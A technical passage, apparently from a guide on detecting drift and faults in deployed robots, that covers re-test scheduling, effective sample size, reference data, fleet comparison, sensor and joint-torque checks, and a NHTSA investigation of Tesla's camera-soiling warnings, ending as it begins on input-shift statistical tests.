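A stricter limit, under which the robot fails the test at 7 failed picks instead of 9, cuts the delay by more than half without extra picks. However, a healthy robot then fails a test about every 2.3 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a needless investigation costs.

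Splitting the same yearly number of picks into small monthly tests does not help at the limit shown. A limit of 4 would cut the delay to 105 days, but a healthy robot would fail a test about every 22 months. Tripling the yearly number of picks shortens the delay to a little over 70 days, whether the operator runs three times as many tests or makes each one three times as long. Longer tests cause fewer false failures, and more frequent tests catch a severe fault sooner. If tests are 90 days apart, the mean delay cannot fall below 45 days, however many picks each test includes.

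Labour is probably the main cost. If a tester takes two minutes to arrange the boxes for each pick and record the result, 200 picks take nearly seven hours and 1,000 take more than 33. The robot makes 90,000 ordinary picks between tests, and a monitor that counts the failures among them can detect the same jump much sooner. However, it cannot replace controlled tests of rare situations.

Singh and Khanday also give an approximate formula for the cheapest interval between tests:

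T = √[(cost of one test + expected cost of false alarms per test) / (η × M × (1/p − 1/2))]

Here η is how often faults occur and M is the extra cost per day while one is present. Suppose, using invented prices, that a failed pick costs $10, so the jump costs $180 a day, and that such a jump happens once every two years. A test costs $500, and each test has a 2% chance of triggering a needless $1,000 investigation, which adds about $20 per test. The cheapest interval is then about 30 days. Because the interval grows with the square root of the cost per test, a test that costs four times as much should run about half as often. The approximation works best when the time between faults is long compared with the detection delay.

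The interval between tests can change over time. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) suggests that where failures become more likely with time, inspections can start far apart and become more frequent. This schedule suits gripper pads and gearboxes, which wear with use, better than camera mounts, which a forklift could hit on any day.

### When the test is easier than the work

All these figures assume the robot fails as often in the test as in ordinary work. Suppose a dirty lens has raised the working failure rate to 3.8%, but a technician always wipes the lens before a test. The robot then fails 2% of its picks during the test, its original rate, and fails the test itself only by chance, about once in 12 years. Running 1,000 picks instead of 200 would measure the clean-lens rate more precisely but would still miss the effect of the dirt.

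The choice of test boxes can have the same effect. If customers order more glossy boxes but the testers keep using the original mix, the testers will still measure 2%.

Snyder and colleagues (2025) showed how large this difference can be on a real robot. They trained a policy to clean up a spill and tested it 50 times with a white towel and a short blue mug, which looked like the objects in its training data. It succeeded in 80% of those trials, but in only 28% of another 50 with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. The statistical methods needed only 7 to 14 trials in each setting to confirm the gap, so a very small test would have revealed it if the testers had included the new objects, while even a long test with only the familiar ones would have missed it. Deployed robots meet more variety than two such settings can cover, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*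 (Agia, 2026) describes the variation they have to handle as open-ended.

Sometimes testers can't safely reproduce the real conditions. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Testing and Maintenance* that nobody would test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire. They use the term proof test coverage for the probability that a test reveals a hidden fault present when the test starts. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a fault the test cannot reveal can stay hidden for the whole life of the system unless a real emergency or a complete overhaul exposes it. The delay formula gives no useful average for such faults, because p is no higher than the false-failure rate.

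Operators can easily remove some of these differences by testing the robot before they clean or recalibrate it and by using boxes from recent orders.

### When the picks are not independent

The binomial formula also assumes that a failed pick does not make the next one more likely to fail, which is untrue when a dropped box disturbs the bin. *Physical AI* adds that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which each job starts from the state left by earlier ones, warns that treating such jobs as independent understates the uncertainty. It recommends analysing each run as a single unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs within a run.

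Even a weak correlation makes the test less informative. Suppose the 200 test picks come from 10 bins of 20, and outcomes within a bin have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the failure count grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 200 picks are only as informative as about 103 independent ones. A healthy robot would then reach 9 failures roughly three times as often as the 2% calculated above. Taking fewer picks from each fill reduces the problem, but refilling more often takes more of the testers' time and makes the test less like ordinary work, in which the robot has to deal with items its earlier picks have disturbed.

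## Decide what to record and what to compare it with

The picking robot's ordinary work between tests can show whether it is drifting, if the operator records suitable signals and has something to compare them with.

### What each signal can reveal

The table compares seven kinds of signal. The speeds are rough estimates for a robot as busy as the picking robot.

| Signal | Cost | Speed | Can reveal | Can miss |
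|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health readings, such as temperature, exposure and dropped frames | Very low, as most robots log them already | Seconds to hours | Overheating, failing electronics, fading light | A healthy sensor that points the wrong way |
| Compressed image features | Moderate computing | Hours to days | Dirt, new lamps, new products, a moved camera | Worn pads, because the images stay the same |
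| Model confidence | Low, if the model supplies it | Hours to days | Unfamiliar inputs | Confident mistakes |
| Residuals | A good model of the healthy robot | Seconds to days | Friction, extra load, slipping wheels | Faults outside the model, such as a dirty lens |
| Episode time and retries | Very low | Hours to days | Trouble that still ends in success | The cause |
| Human interventions | Staff time to log each one | Days to weeks | Failures that the robot does not register | Help that nobody logs |
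| Outcome labels | Low with a scale or scanner, high by hand | Days to weeks | A higher failure rate, whatever its cause | Declines for which the robot still compensates |

A neural network can compress an image into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Similar images produce similar lists, and an operator can run statistical tests on the lists. The operator should also keep some of the original images, because if an update changes the network, its new lists will not be comparable with the old ones, and someone will have to run the reference images through it again.

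A residual is the difference between the value a model of the robot predicts, such as the motor current for a given movement, and the value the robot's sensors measure. The gearbox studies showed that temperature alone can produce a large residual.

A model's confidence is easy to record but hard to interpret. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists several signals that need no labels, including a model's confidence, how often it predicts each class, and how evenly it spreads probability over the options. It also describes a nine-year study of seven models that predict kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the actual rates. A model that scores grasps could go wrong in the same way. If the gripper's pads wear down, it may still assign 95% confidence to a grip that now slips.

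Recording retries can reveal a decline that the final failure rate partly hides. Suppose the picking robot may try each box twice and the two attempts fail independently. A final failure rate of 2% then means that 14.1% of first attempts fail, since 0.141² = 0.02. If wear raises the first-attempt failure rate to 19.5%, the final failure rate rises to 3.8%. That adds 54 retries a day but only 18 failures. The increase in retries is nearly five times their usual daily variation, while the increase in failures is about four times theirs.

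An outcome label has to describe the result the customer cares about. *Physical AI* treats completed movements and apparent grasps as intermediate events, because neither proves that the task succeeded. For the picking robot, a scale on the outgoing conveyor gives a better label than a sensor that detects closed fingers.

A drift monitor needs both inputs and outcomes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, concludes that a model's errors are in general unsuitable for monitoring drift, because errors reveal only the changes that affect them. In *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that followed errors raised alarms even when only the inputs had changed, and wrongly implied that the model needed retraining. A monitor that followed both inputs and errors was the only one that raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of drift correctly each time.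 However, the data were artificial, and the monitor was the paper's own.

Each record also needs enough detail for someone to interpret it months later. *Physical AI* recommends keeping the observation, the intended action, the measured response, any intervention and the verified outcome, together with the hardware and software configuration. It also counts aborted attempts. For interventions, it recommends recording the number per scheduled hour, the minutes of operator time and the reason, since ten long rescues are a much greater burden than ten quick nudges.

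### Count episodes, not frames

A camera that takes 10 images a second records 200 during a 20-second pick. These provide far less evidence than 200 independent images would, because each is nearly a copy of the one before. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains that when the robot and the scene are still, successive images differ only by sensor noise, so an object detector responds to them in much the same way. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) points out that many drift methods assume the data points are independent.

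The effective sample size is the number of independent values that would estimate an average equally well. Let r be the lag-one correlation, which is the correlation between each value and the next. In a simple autoregressive series, each value's distance from the average is r times the previous one plus fresh noise, so values k steps apart have a correlation of r^k. Compared with independent data, this multiplies the variance of the average by about 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), which equals (1 + r)/(1 − r). The effective sample size is therefore

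n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

Suppose that image brightness has a lag-one correlation of 0.95. The 200 frames are then worth 200 × 0.05/1.95, or about 5 independent ones.

Suppose the frames from one pick are darker than the reference average by 0.3 standard deviations. If software treats the frames as independent, the standard error is 0.07 standard deviations, and the gap is more than four times as large. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 45,000 comparisons. With the effective sample size, the standard error is 0.44 standard deviations, and a gap this large or larger would occur by chance about half the time.

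Climate researchers use the same correction. The course notes *Accounting for Autocorrelation* apply it to 160 seasonal temperatures with a lag-one correlation of 0.91. Those temperatures carry as much information as about 7 independent values, so the margin of error on the warming trend grows from 0.021 to 0.146 °C per decade.

The formula has conditions. The documentation of NCL's *equiv_sample_size*, a function for analysing climate data, restricts it to series with positive correlation and at least about 50 values. For other patterns, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on fluid simulations, gives a version that adds up the correlations at every distance:

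n_eff = n / (1 + 2 × sum over k of (1 − k/n) × ρ_k)

Here ρ_k is the correlation between values k steps apart. For the 200 frames, this version gives 5.7.

Some correlations last for a whole episode. A glossy box stays glossy throughout the pick, so the hundredth image of it adds almost no information about how the robot will handle the next box. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives a similar example. If an oncoming car's reflective surface causes one error in locating it, the problem recurs throughout the encounter, so the errors are not independent.

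The episode is therefore usually the right unit. Software can reduce each pick to one row of numbers, such as the brightness just before the gripper descends, the highest force, the duration and the number of retries. A maximum preserves a brief slip that an average would hide. Luo and colleagues likewise treat each episode, such as one aircraft's taxi along a runway, as one data point. A patrol robot without clear episodes could use one lap of its route.

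Successive episodes can still be correlated, like the test picks that shared a bin. If the lag-one correlation between picks is 0.3, a day's 1,000 picks provide about as much information as 540 independent ones. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tested two remedies in simulation: including the correlation in the variance estimate, or raising the alarm threshold. In one case with a correlation of 0.25, the two gave similar false alarm rates and detection delays.

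### Fixed and rolling references

The software can compare new data with a fixed reference, which is always the same set of recordings, or with a rolling reference, which is data from a recent period that moves forward in time.

The picking robot's slow decline is easy to detect against a fixed reference, but hard to detect against the previous week. Suppose that on day 100 a monitor compares the last 7 days with the 7 days before them. It finds about 276 failures against 266. Chance typically moves that difference by about 23, so an increase of 10 doesn't stand out, and next week's comparison will look much the same. A fixed reference of 7 days at the original rate contains about 140 failures, which is 136 fewer than in the latest week.

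Longer windows make a rolling reference more sensitive to slow change. If the monitor compares the last 30 days with the 30 before, the difference is about 180 failures and the typical chance variation is about 45. However, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* notes that large windows may miss rapid drift, for which small windows are better suited.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes two further options. The first is a growing window, which keeps its starting point and adds new data as they arrive. In a steady decline like the picking robot's, this hides about half the change, because the average since day 0 rises half as fast as the current rate. The second is a model trained on the reference period, such as a model of healthy motor current, which replaces the reference data in the comparison.

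Fixed references can also require less computing. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on online retail, used both kinds and reports that the fixed version needed substantially less.

The main weakness of fixed references is that they become outdated. Once the warehouse has changed its lamps and half its products, a reference from last year may trigger an alarm every day. The operator then has to replace it with data from a period when someone has confirmed that the robot worked well. If staff replace the reference after every alarm just to silence it, it becomes a rolling reference that is updated at each alarm. Keeping the old versions lets the operator compare the robot's current data with the original reference.

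The reference should also be large. If the true failure rate is 2%, a reference of 1,000 picks could easily contain 16 or 24 failures instead of the expected 20, and that error would affect every later comparison. With 10,000 picks, the typical error in the measured failure rate falls from about 0.44 to 0.14 percentage points.

A sensible arrangement is to use both references, a rolling one for sudden changes and a fixed one for slow decline.

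### References that match the season, shift or task

A robot that works under a skylight needs reference data from both June and December. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) describe a method that compares new data with reference data from the same context, such as time of day, lighting or weather. In their example, a batch of night-time images containing only wolves and owls should not cause an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch should. They argue against the common practice of making a detector less sensitive to stop unwanted alarms, because a less sensitive detector also misses more of the harmful changes.

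Matching by task can distinguish between the two earlier explanations for a 4% failure rate, more glossy boxes or worn fingers. If glossy boxes now make up 30% of the work, the robot's original failure rates for each kind of box would give 4% overall, which suggests that the new mix caused the increase. If glossy boxes still make up 10%, the original rates would give 2%, so an observed 4% means the robot handles the boxes worse than before.

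The operator has to choose the context carefully, because the method is designed to ignore any change that the context explains. If software matched images by their own brightness, a dirty lens could be mistaken for a cloudy day. The clock, the order system or a separate light sensor is a safer source of context.

Matching also divides the data into smaller groups. If one box in ten is glossy, 1,000 glossy picks take ten days to collect. The reference must already include the condition being matched, so a robot in its first winter has no data from an earlier December to compare with.

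### Compare robots with one another

Other robots at the same site can fill that gap, since they experience the same winter conditions at the same time. In *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines*, Hendrickx, Meert and colleagues (2019) group machines by how similarly they behave and treat those outside the majority as possibly faulty. They tested this method on electric motors with a voltage fault, and it usually outperformed a conventional approach. The method needs no historical data, but it assumes that most machines are healthy, do similar work and share an environment. Where the work differs, Hendrickx and colleagues suggest correcting for known effects such as speed, or comparing only similar machines.

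| Which robots changed? | First suspects |
|---|---|
| One, while its peers stay steady | Its sensors, joints or gripper, or a local condition such as sunlight from a nearby door |
| All, at about the same time | Lighting, products or a shared software update |
| Only those with one software version or gripper type | That version or part |
| All, slowly | The surroundings, or parts of the same age that wear together |

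Even healthy robots differ slightly, so it is better to compare how far each robot's readings have shifted from its own reference. Suppose one robot's shoulder motor normally draws 2.0 amps and now draws 2.4, while the same motor in its peers has risen by 0.1 amps. A cold morning may explain the shared rise, but the remaining 0.3 amps needs a closer look.

Each robot also needs its own reference, because comparing it with its peers cannot reveal a change that affects them all equally. The software presented in *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) compares hospitals' data and gives one score for the overall spread and another for how far each hospital lies from the rest. Applied to robots, the second score would help to pick out a single bad gripper. If the gripper pads on all ten robots in a fleet wore at the same pace, however, both scores could stay the same.

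An average over the whole fleet can hide a problem in a few robots. If one robot in ten fails on 3.8% of picks and the others on 2%, the fleet's average is 2.18%. *Physical AI* therefore recommends separating results by configuration. It also suggests releasing new software to a few robots first, so that they can be compared with robots running the old version under the same conditions. Larger fleets need stricter alarm limits because more robots mean more chances for a false alarm.

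### Short standard checks

Ordinary picks vary so much that small changes take many episodes to detect. A short standard check removes most of that variation by giving the robot the same simple task each time. For example, each morning the arm moves to a fixed position and the camera views a printed marker bolted to the frame. Software records where the marker appears in the image and how sharp and bright it is.

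For the camera described earlier, a turn of 1 degree moves the image by about 19 pixels. If software can locate the marker to within one pixel, it can detect a turn of about 0.05 degrees, which shifts the robot's reach by only 0.7 mm. One image may be enough to detect this. If a forklift knocks the camera at a random moment, a reliable daily check finds the damage half a day later on average.

Similar checks might record the force reading of an empty gripper, the motor current during a fixed movement, or whether a standard box slips during a gentle tug. Like the scheduled test, they should run before any cleaning or recalibration. A check that always runs on a cold gearbox gives comparable readings but misses faults that appear only when the gearbox is warm, so an occasional check at the end of a shift is useful.

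The marker can fade, collect dust or come loose. A second marker helps to tell a moved marker from a moved camera. If the camera is on the wrist, an error in the arm's position also shifts both markers in the image, so the check shows that something has moved but not which part.

A one-minute check every day takes 90 minutes a quarter, compared with nearly seven hours for the 200-pick test. Unlike full re-validation, the daily check does not estimate how often the robot fails, and it covers only the few parts it uses. A robot could detect its marker perfectly every morning and still drop boxes that have a new coating.

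## Check the sensors and joints directly

An operator can check many parts of a robot without knowing whether any pick succeeded. A bolted-down marker has a known position, a gyroscope at rest should read almost zero, and a joint that repeats a movement should need about the same torque, or turning force, each time. The operator can also tell from a wrong reading which part to look at, but not from a rising failure count.

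### Blur and dirt on the lens

Blur softens edges, so software can measure sharpness from how abruptly the brightness changes in a picture of the printed marker. A common sharpness score is the variance of the Laplacian over the whole marker. The Laplacian at each pixel is the sum of its four neighbours' brightness minus four times its own. If brightness jumps from 50 to 200 where a black stripe meets a white one, the Laplacian is 150 on the dark side of the edge, −150 on the bright side and 0 wherever the brightness is constant. If blur spreads the edge over five steps of 30, the values of 150 and −150 shrink to 30 and −30. With stripes 20 pixels wide, this blur lowers the score from 2,250 to 90.

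Noise can hide the blur by raising the score. In a dim room the camera amplifies its signal, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels adds 500 to the variance, so the blurred picture would score 590. Averaging ten pictures before calculating the score cuts the added 500 to 50. The marker, lamp and exposure should also be the same every time, because a plain cardboard box gives a low score even through a clean lens.

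A thin film of dust or grease may leave edges fairly sharp, but it lowers the marker's contrast:

contrast = (white − black) / (white + black)

Suppose the white stripes read 200 and the black ones 20, a contrast of 0.82. If the lamp fades to half its brightness, the readings become 100 and 10 and the contrast stays at 0.82. If a film of dirt passes 90% of the light and adds 30 levels of glare, the readings become 210 and 48 and the contrast falls to 0.63. The dirt also makes the whole image slightly brighter, so a check of average brightness alone would miss it. The formula needs pixel values proportional to the light, so the software must first undo the brightness curve that many cameras apply to their images.

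Specks need a different method because a speck may never cover the marker. Software can average the images from a whole day of picks. The boxes lie differently each time and blend into an even grey, while a speck darkens the same spot in every image. If a pixel's brightness varies by 40 levels from pick to pick, its average over 1,000 independent images varies by only about 1.3. A speck that blocks 5% of the light at an average brightness of 120 lowers that spot by 6 levels, enough to stand out from this variation. The bin rim and fixed shadows also remain in the average, so the software should compare it with the same average from the reference period.

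### Where known points appear in the image

Reprojection error is the distance, in pixels, between the place where a known point should appear in an image and the place where it does appear. To calculate it, the software needs the point's position relative to the camera and the camera's focal length f in pixels. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres away should appear at

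u = f × X/Z + c

where c is the centre of the image. The picking robot's camera has an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, so f is about 1,109 and c is 640. A marker corner 0.1 m to the side and 0.8 m away should appear at pixel 779. If it appears at 798, the error is 19 pixels, about what a turn of 1 degree produces.

The pattern of errors can show what has moved if there are markers at different distances and in different parts of the image. The table gives the shift for two markers. The nearer one could be on a post beside the bin.

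| Change | Marker at 0.4 m | Marker at 0.8 m |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camera turned by 1 degree | 19 pixels | 19 pixels |
| Camera slid 5 mm sideways | 14 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Far marker knocked 5 mm sideways | 0 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Focal length up by 1%, markers 500 pixels from the centre | 5 pixels outward | 5 pixels outward |

The software has to calculate the error with the stored calibration. Many calibration routines estimate a new position for the camera and report how well the points fit it. That error can be tiny even when the camera has moved a long way, because the routine has corrected for the movement. If the robot recalibrates itself, the operator should record how much each recalibration changes the camera's estimated position. A series of small corrections in the same direction suggests that the mount is slipping.

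### Agreement between a camera and a lidar

A vehicle or mobile robot seldom has a marker in view, but it may carry two sensors that observe the same objects. For example, a lamp post produces a jump in a lidar's distance readings, from the post to whatever lies behind it, and usually an edge in the camera image. If the stored calibration between the sensors is right, the jump and the edge should line up.

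The check has four steps. The software picks out lidar points where the distance jumps, uses the stored calibration to project them into the image, measures the strength of the image edge at each projected point, and adds up the results:

score = sum over all points of (size of the distance jump × strength of the image edge)

It then repeats the calculation with the assumed camera angle changed slightly in each direction. If a different angle keeps giving a better score over hundreds of scenes, one sensor has probably turned relative to the other. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-degree turn moves the projected points by about 9 pixels, enough to miss most edges.

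A single scene can be misleading, since a blank wall has few edges and a shadow has an edge in the image but none in the distance readings. Timing errors also look like misalignment. If a vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second and its two sensors record 50 milliseconds apart, they will appear misaligned by one degree. Scenes recorded while the vehicle is stopped or driving straight are safer to use. The check also misses a bend in a bracket that holds both sensors, because they stay aligned with each other while both point the wrong way.

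### The Tesla investigation

A camera check can also miss a problem with the camera. A public example is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs an attentive driver. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras and warn the driver.

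NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

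Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The agency then moved to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that this step is required before the agency can seek a recall. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still open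 in mid-October 2026, so the failure of the warning software remains an alleged defect.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to answer questions about the software. The agency asked how often the software was right, how often it raised a false alarm and how often it missed poor visibility. It also asked how long after an obstruction came into view the alert appeared, and about a 2024 update that changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Finally, it asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases.

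These crashes mostly involve temporary poor visibility rather than ageing. Glare may last a few seconds, and the agency's definition excludes conditions the car can clear itself, such as rain that the wipers remove. A drift monitor that compares one week with another would be far too slow to help. Still, the crashes show that operators who rely on a soiling check need to test it. An operator could cover the lens with a series of increasingly hazy films and record when the check first raises an alarm and when picks start to fail. If the picks fail first, the alarm limit is too lax. Searching the logs for alarms will not reveal what the check missed, so someone also has to look at images from failed picks that raised no alarm.

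### Readings at rest

A stationary gyroscope should measure almost no rotation. The software confirms from the wheel sensors and brakes that the robot is standing still, then averages the readings. If single readings vary by 0.1 degrees per second and the sensor takes 100 a second, the average over ten seconds varies by only about 0.003. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second, the size that put the earlier mobile robot 31 cm off course in a minute, is then about three times that noise. The Earth's rotation is 0.004 degrees per second, so a check this sensitive should always run with the robot facing the same way, for instance on its charging dock.

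An accelerometer at rest measures gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the combined reading from its three axes has changed, the sensor is at fault. If the combined reading is still right but the readings of individual axes have changed, the sensor or the robot has tilted. A tilt of 1 degree changes the reading of a horizontal axis by about 0.17 m/s² and barely changes the vertical one. At a dock with a level floor, a tilt suggests a loose sensor mount or a flat tyre.

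The gripper's weight is a useful test load for a force sensor at the wrist. The arm holds the empty gripper pointing down and then pointing up, so the weight first pulls on the sensor and then pushes on it. Suppose the gripper weighs 10 N and the readings are 11.5 N and −7.5 N. Half their sum, 2 N, is the zero drift. Half their difference, 9.5 N, is the measured weight, so the sensor reads forces 5% too low. Resetting the sensor to zero would correct the 2 N drift but not the 5% error.

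Readings taken at rest miss some faults. A gyroscope may read zero on the dock and still measure a 90-degree turn as 88 degrees. Turning the robot through a full circle between two sightings of the same marker would expose that error.

### Torque during a repeated movement

To check a joint, the operator makes it repeat a movement and checks the torque it needs. Many arms do not measure joint torque directly, so their software estimates it from motor current. The residual is the measured or estimated torque minus the torque that a model predicts a healthy joint would need to accelerate the arm, hold it up against gravity and overcome friction. A recording of the same movement from the reference period can replace the model if the speed, path and load match. The two recordings must also line up in time, because a delay of a tenth of a second during fast acceleration can produce a large residual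 in a healthy joint.

A simple manoeuvre separates friction from gravity. The arm passes through the same position at the same slow, steady speed twice, once going up and once going down. Friction opposes the movement, so it adds to the torque the motor needs on the way up and reduces it on the way down, when it helps hold the arm back. The torque needed against gravity is the same both times, so half the difference between the two measured torques is due to friction and half their sum is due to gravity. The figures below are invented.

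| Condition | Torque going up | Torque going down | Friction | Gravity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy, warm, empty gripper | 36 Nm | 24 Nm | 6 Nm | 30 Nm |
| Healthy, warm, holding a weight | 41.5 Nm | 28.5 Nm | 6.5 Nm | 35 Nm |
| Healthy, 30 °C colder, empty gripper | 38 Nm | 22 Nm | 8 Nm | 30 Nm |
| Worn, warm, empty gripper | 38 Nm | 22 Nm | 8 Nm | 30 Nm |

The extra weight mostly increases the torque needed to counter gravity, but it also raises friction a little because it presses the gear teeth together harder. The cold joint and the worn joint give identical torque readings at that one speed, so the operator needs to know the temperature to tell them apart.

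### Separating wear from temperature and load

Standard industrial robots have no temperature sensor in the gearbox, as Bauer and colleagues point out. They estimate the temperature of the grease from the heat that friction produces and the heat that escapes through the housing:

C × dT/dt = |friction torque × motor speed| − K × (T − housing temperature)

Here T is the grease temperature, C is the heat needed to warm the grease by one degree, and K describes how easily heat passes into the housing. A cheap sensor on the outside of the gearbox measures the housing temperature. That reading alone is a poor guide to the grease temperature, because in one of their runs the grease stayed about 10 °C hotter than the housing. Their estimates of the grease temperature were off by 1.3 °C on average.

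The estimated temperature then goes into a friction model. For a joint turning steadily at speed v, the model has the form

friction = τ_C + (τ_s − τ_C) × exp(−(v/v_s)^δ) + σ × v

The term τ_s is the friction when the joint starts to move, and τ_C is the level it falls towards as the surfaces begin to slide. The speed v_s and the exponent δ describe how quickly it falls, and σv is the drag of the grease, which grows with speed. All of these except δ vary with temperature. Based on the earlier figures for a 50 °C difference, friction changes by roughly 1% per degree. An error of 1.3 °C in the estimate would then change the expected friction by a little over 1%, far less than the one-third increase in the table.

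The method may underestimate wear. Bauer and colleagues designed it to correct a robot's movements and tested it on a joint without an external load. Their heat equation takes the friction torque from the friction model, but a worn gearbox produces more heat than that model predicts, so the estimated temperature may be too low. The model would then predict the higher friction of a colder gearbox, and the residual would reflect only part of the wear. The housing sensor should correct some of this error, but the experiments did not include a worn gearbox.

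Matching the conditions is simpler. The robot runs the same warm-up routine, empties its gripper and performs the test movement at the same point in every shift. If the operator also notes the housing temperature and occasionally runs the test cold, the results build up a curve of friction against temperature for that joint. A reading from a cold morning should lie on the existing curve, whereas a worn joint gives readings above it at every temperature.

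If the robot can't perform a test movement, the timing of a change can help identify its cause. Lee and colleagues simulated heat, heavy loads and aged joints separately. The effects of heat built up gradually during an episode, the extra load applied only while the gripper held an object, and the wear stayed at full strength in the affected joints throughout. These patterns are less distinct on real robots, but friction that returns to normal every afternoon is unlikely to come from worn gears.

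A model of a healthy joint also has to cover the loads and movements the joint experiences when the robot is at work. Otherwise an operator could mistake the model's errors for damage, as could have happened with the friction network Scholl and colleagues trained.

### Evidence from worn and failed robots

Experiments support the idea that joint damage raises torque, although few of them followed ordinary wear for long. Bauer and colleagues cite work by Bittencourt and others, who included load and temperature in a friction model and then looked for departures from the model as signs of gear wear. In another experiment, Izagirre and others found that when a robot's joint mechanism malfunctioned, torque rose along the whole path, not only in certain positions.

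Kermenov, Nabissi and colleagues (2023) used that second result in *Anomaly Detection and Concept Drift Adaptation for Dynamic Systems* to build an early system for telling a fault from a change of task. They worked with a collaborative robot, an arm designed to work near people, which may run several programs in one day. They called a change of program "concept drift", but under the definitions used here it is mainly input shift, because it changes the movements and loads in the monitor's input data.

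In their system, a neural network examined the positions and torques of all six joints in 3.8-second windows and scored how unusual each window was. If a score was more than 7% above the highest score in normal operation, the system treated this as a new robot program and retrained itself. Otherwise, it aligned the latest torque readings from one joint with a 25-second reference recording and raised a fault alarm if the average difference was too large.

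The network flagged the new program in 12 of 67 windows, which Kermenov and colleagues considered enough because a single flag starts the retraining. It flagged no windows from the original program, with or without a fault. However, the data covered only about five minutes from one robot, and the researchers simulated the fault by randomly increasing the recorded torque of the base joint by about 10% on average. A gearbox 10 °C colder than usual could raise friction by a similar percentage. The experiment also did not test whether a severe fault could look like a new program, which would make the system retrain on a damaged robot and treat its condition as normal.

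*Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026) uses up to three years of recordings from 21 robots in an automotive fleet of about 5,000. Five of the robots had confirmed mechanical failures on known dates, and the other sixteen had no documented mechanical problem. The recordings contain the difference between the torque the controller commanded and the torque it measured for each of a robot's six joints, sampled five times a second.

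A working joint jumps between waiting, moving fast and holding a load. Models that learn to reproduce the signal tend to smooth these states into an average, which can hide early damage. The method avoids this by recording which combinations of readings occur:

1. It groups each reading with the two before it, which gives a point in three dimensions.
2. It divides each dimension into 100 intervals, making a grid of a million cells.
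3. During a healthy period, such as the first three months, it marks every cell that the joint visits.
4. Later, it gives a reading a score of 1 if it falls in an unmarked cell and 0 if it does not.
5. It averages the last 5,000 scores, which cover about 17 minutes at five readings a second.

If 400 of the last 5,000 readings fall in unmarked cells, the indicator is 0.08. Each joint has its own indicator, so maintenance staff can also use a rise to identify which joint to inspect. The method takes an average of 0.28 seconds to process a complete recording.

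On the robots that failed, the indicator tended to rise as the failure approached. Its average rank correlation with time was 0.61, where 1 would mean a rise without any reversals. The best neural network scored 0.52. In a simulation of gradual damage, the new method reached 0.998, so the task was much easier in simulation than on real robots.

Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues did not set an alarm limit, so their study gives neither a warning time in days nor a false alarm rate. Two of their summary scores give a rough idea of how hard it would be to choose a limit. One implies that the indicator's normal variation on healthy robots was about 30% of its average rise on failed ones, so a typical failure would stand out, but not by much. The other implies that the indicator's value at failure varied between robots with a standard deviation of about 62% of the average rise, so a limit that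 suits one robot could be too high for another.

With only five failures, these figures are uncertain, and the paper calls them indicative. Suppose an operator chose an alarm limit that caught all five failures and raised no alarms on the 16 healthy robots. Even if the 21 robots were a random sample, the 95% confidence bounds would allow for that limit missing up to 45% of failures in the whole fleet and raising false alarms on up to 17% of healthy robots. Even rare false alarms also add up across many joints. In a fleet of 5,000 robots with 30,000 joints, one false alarm per joint every ten years would mean about eight a day.

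The method also depends on the robot doing the same work over time. If someone reprograms it, the marked cells become obsolete and the operator has to record a new healthy period. The indicator also doesn't account for temperature, so cells marked only between June and August may not include the torque of a healthy gearbox in January.

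## Test whether the robot's inputs have changed

A statistical test can compare the robot's recent ordinary inputs with reference data and assess whether chance alone could explain the difference. It can detect changes that nobody anticipated, such as a new kind of box or a lamp of a different colour, whereas checks on a marker or a joint cover only the faults that someone expected.

### Compare two batches of data

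For a single reading, such as the average brightness of the image at the start of each pick, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For every brightness level x, software calculates the share of picks at or below that level in the reference data, F_ref(x), and in the new data, F_new(x). The test result is the largest gap between the two:

D = largest value over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

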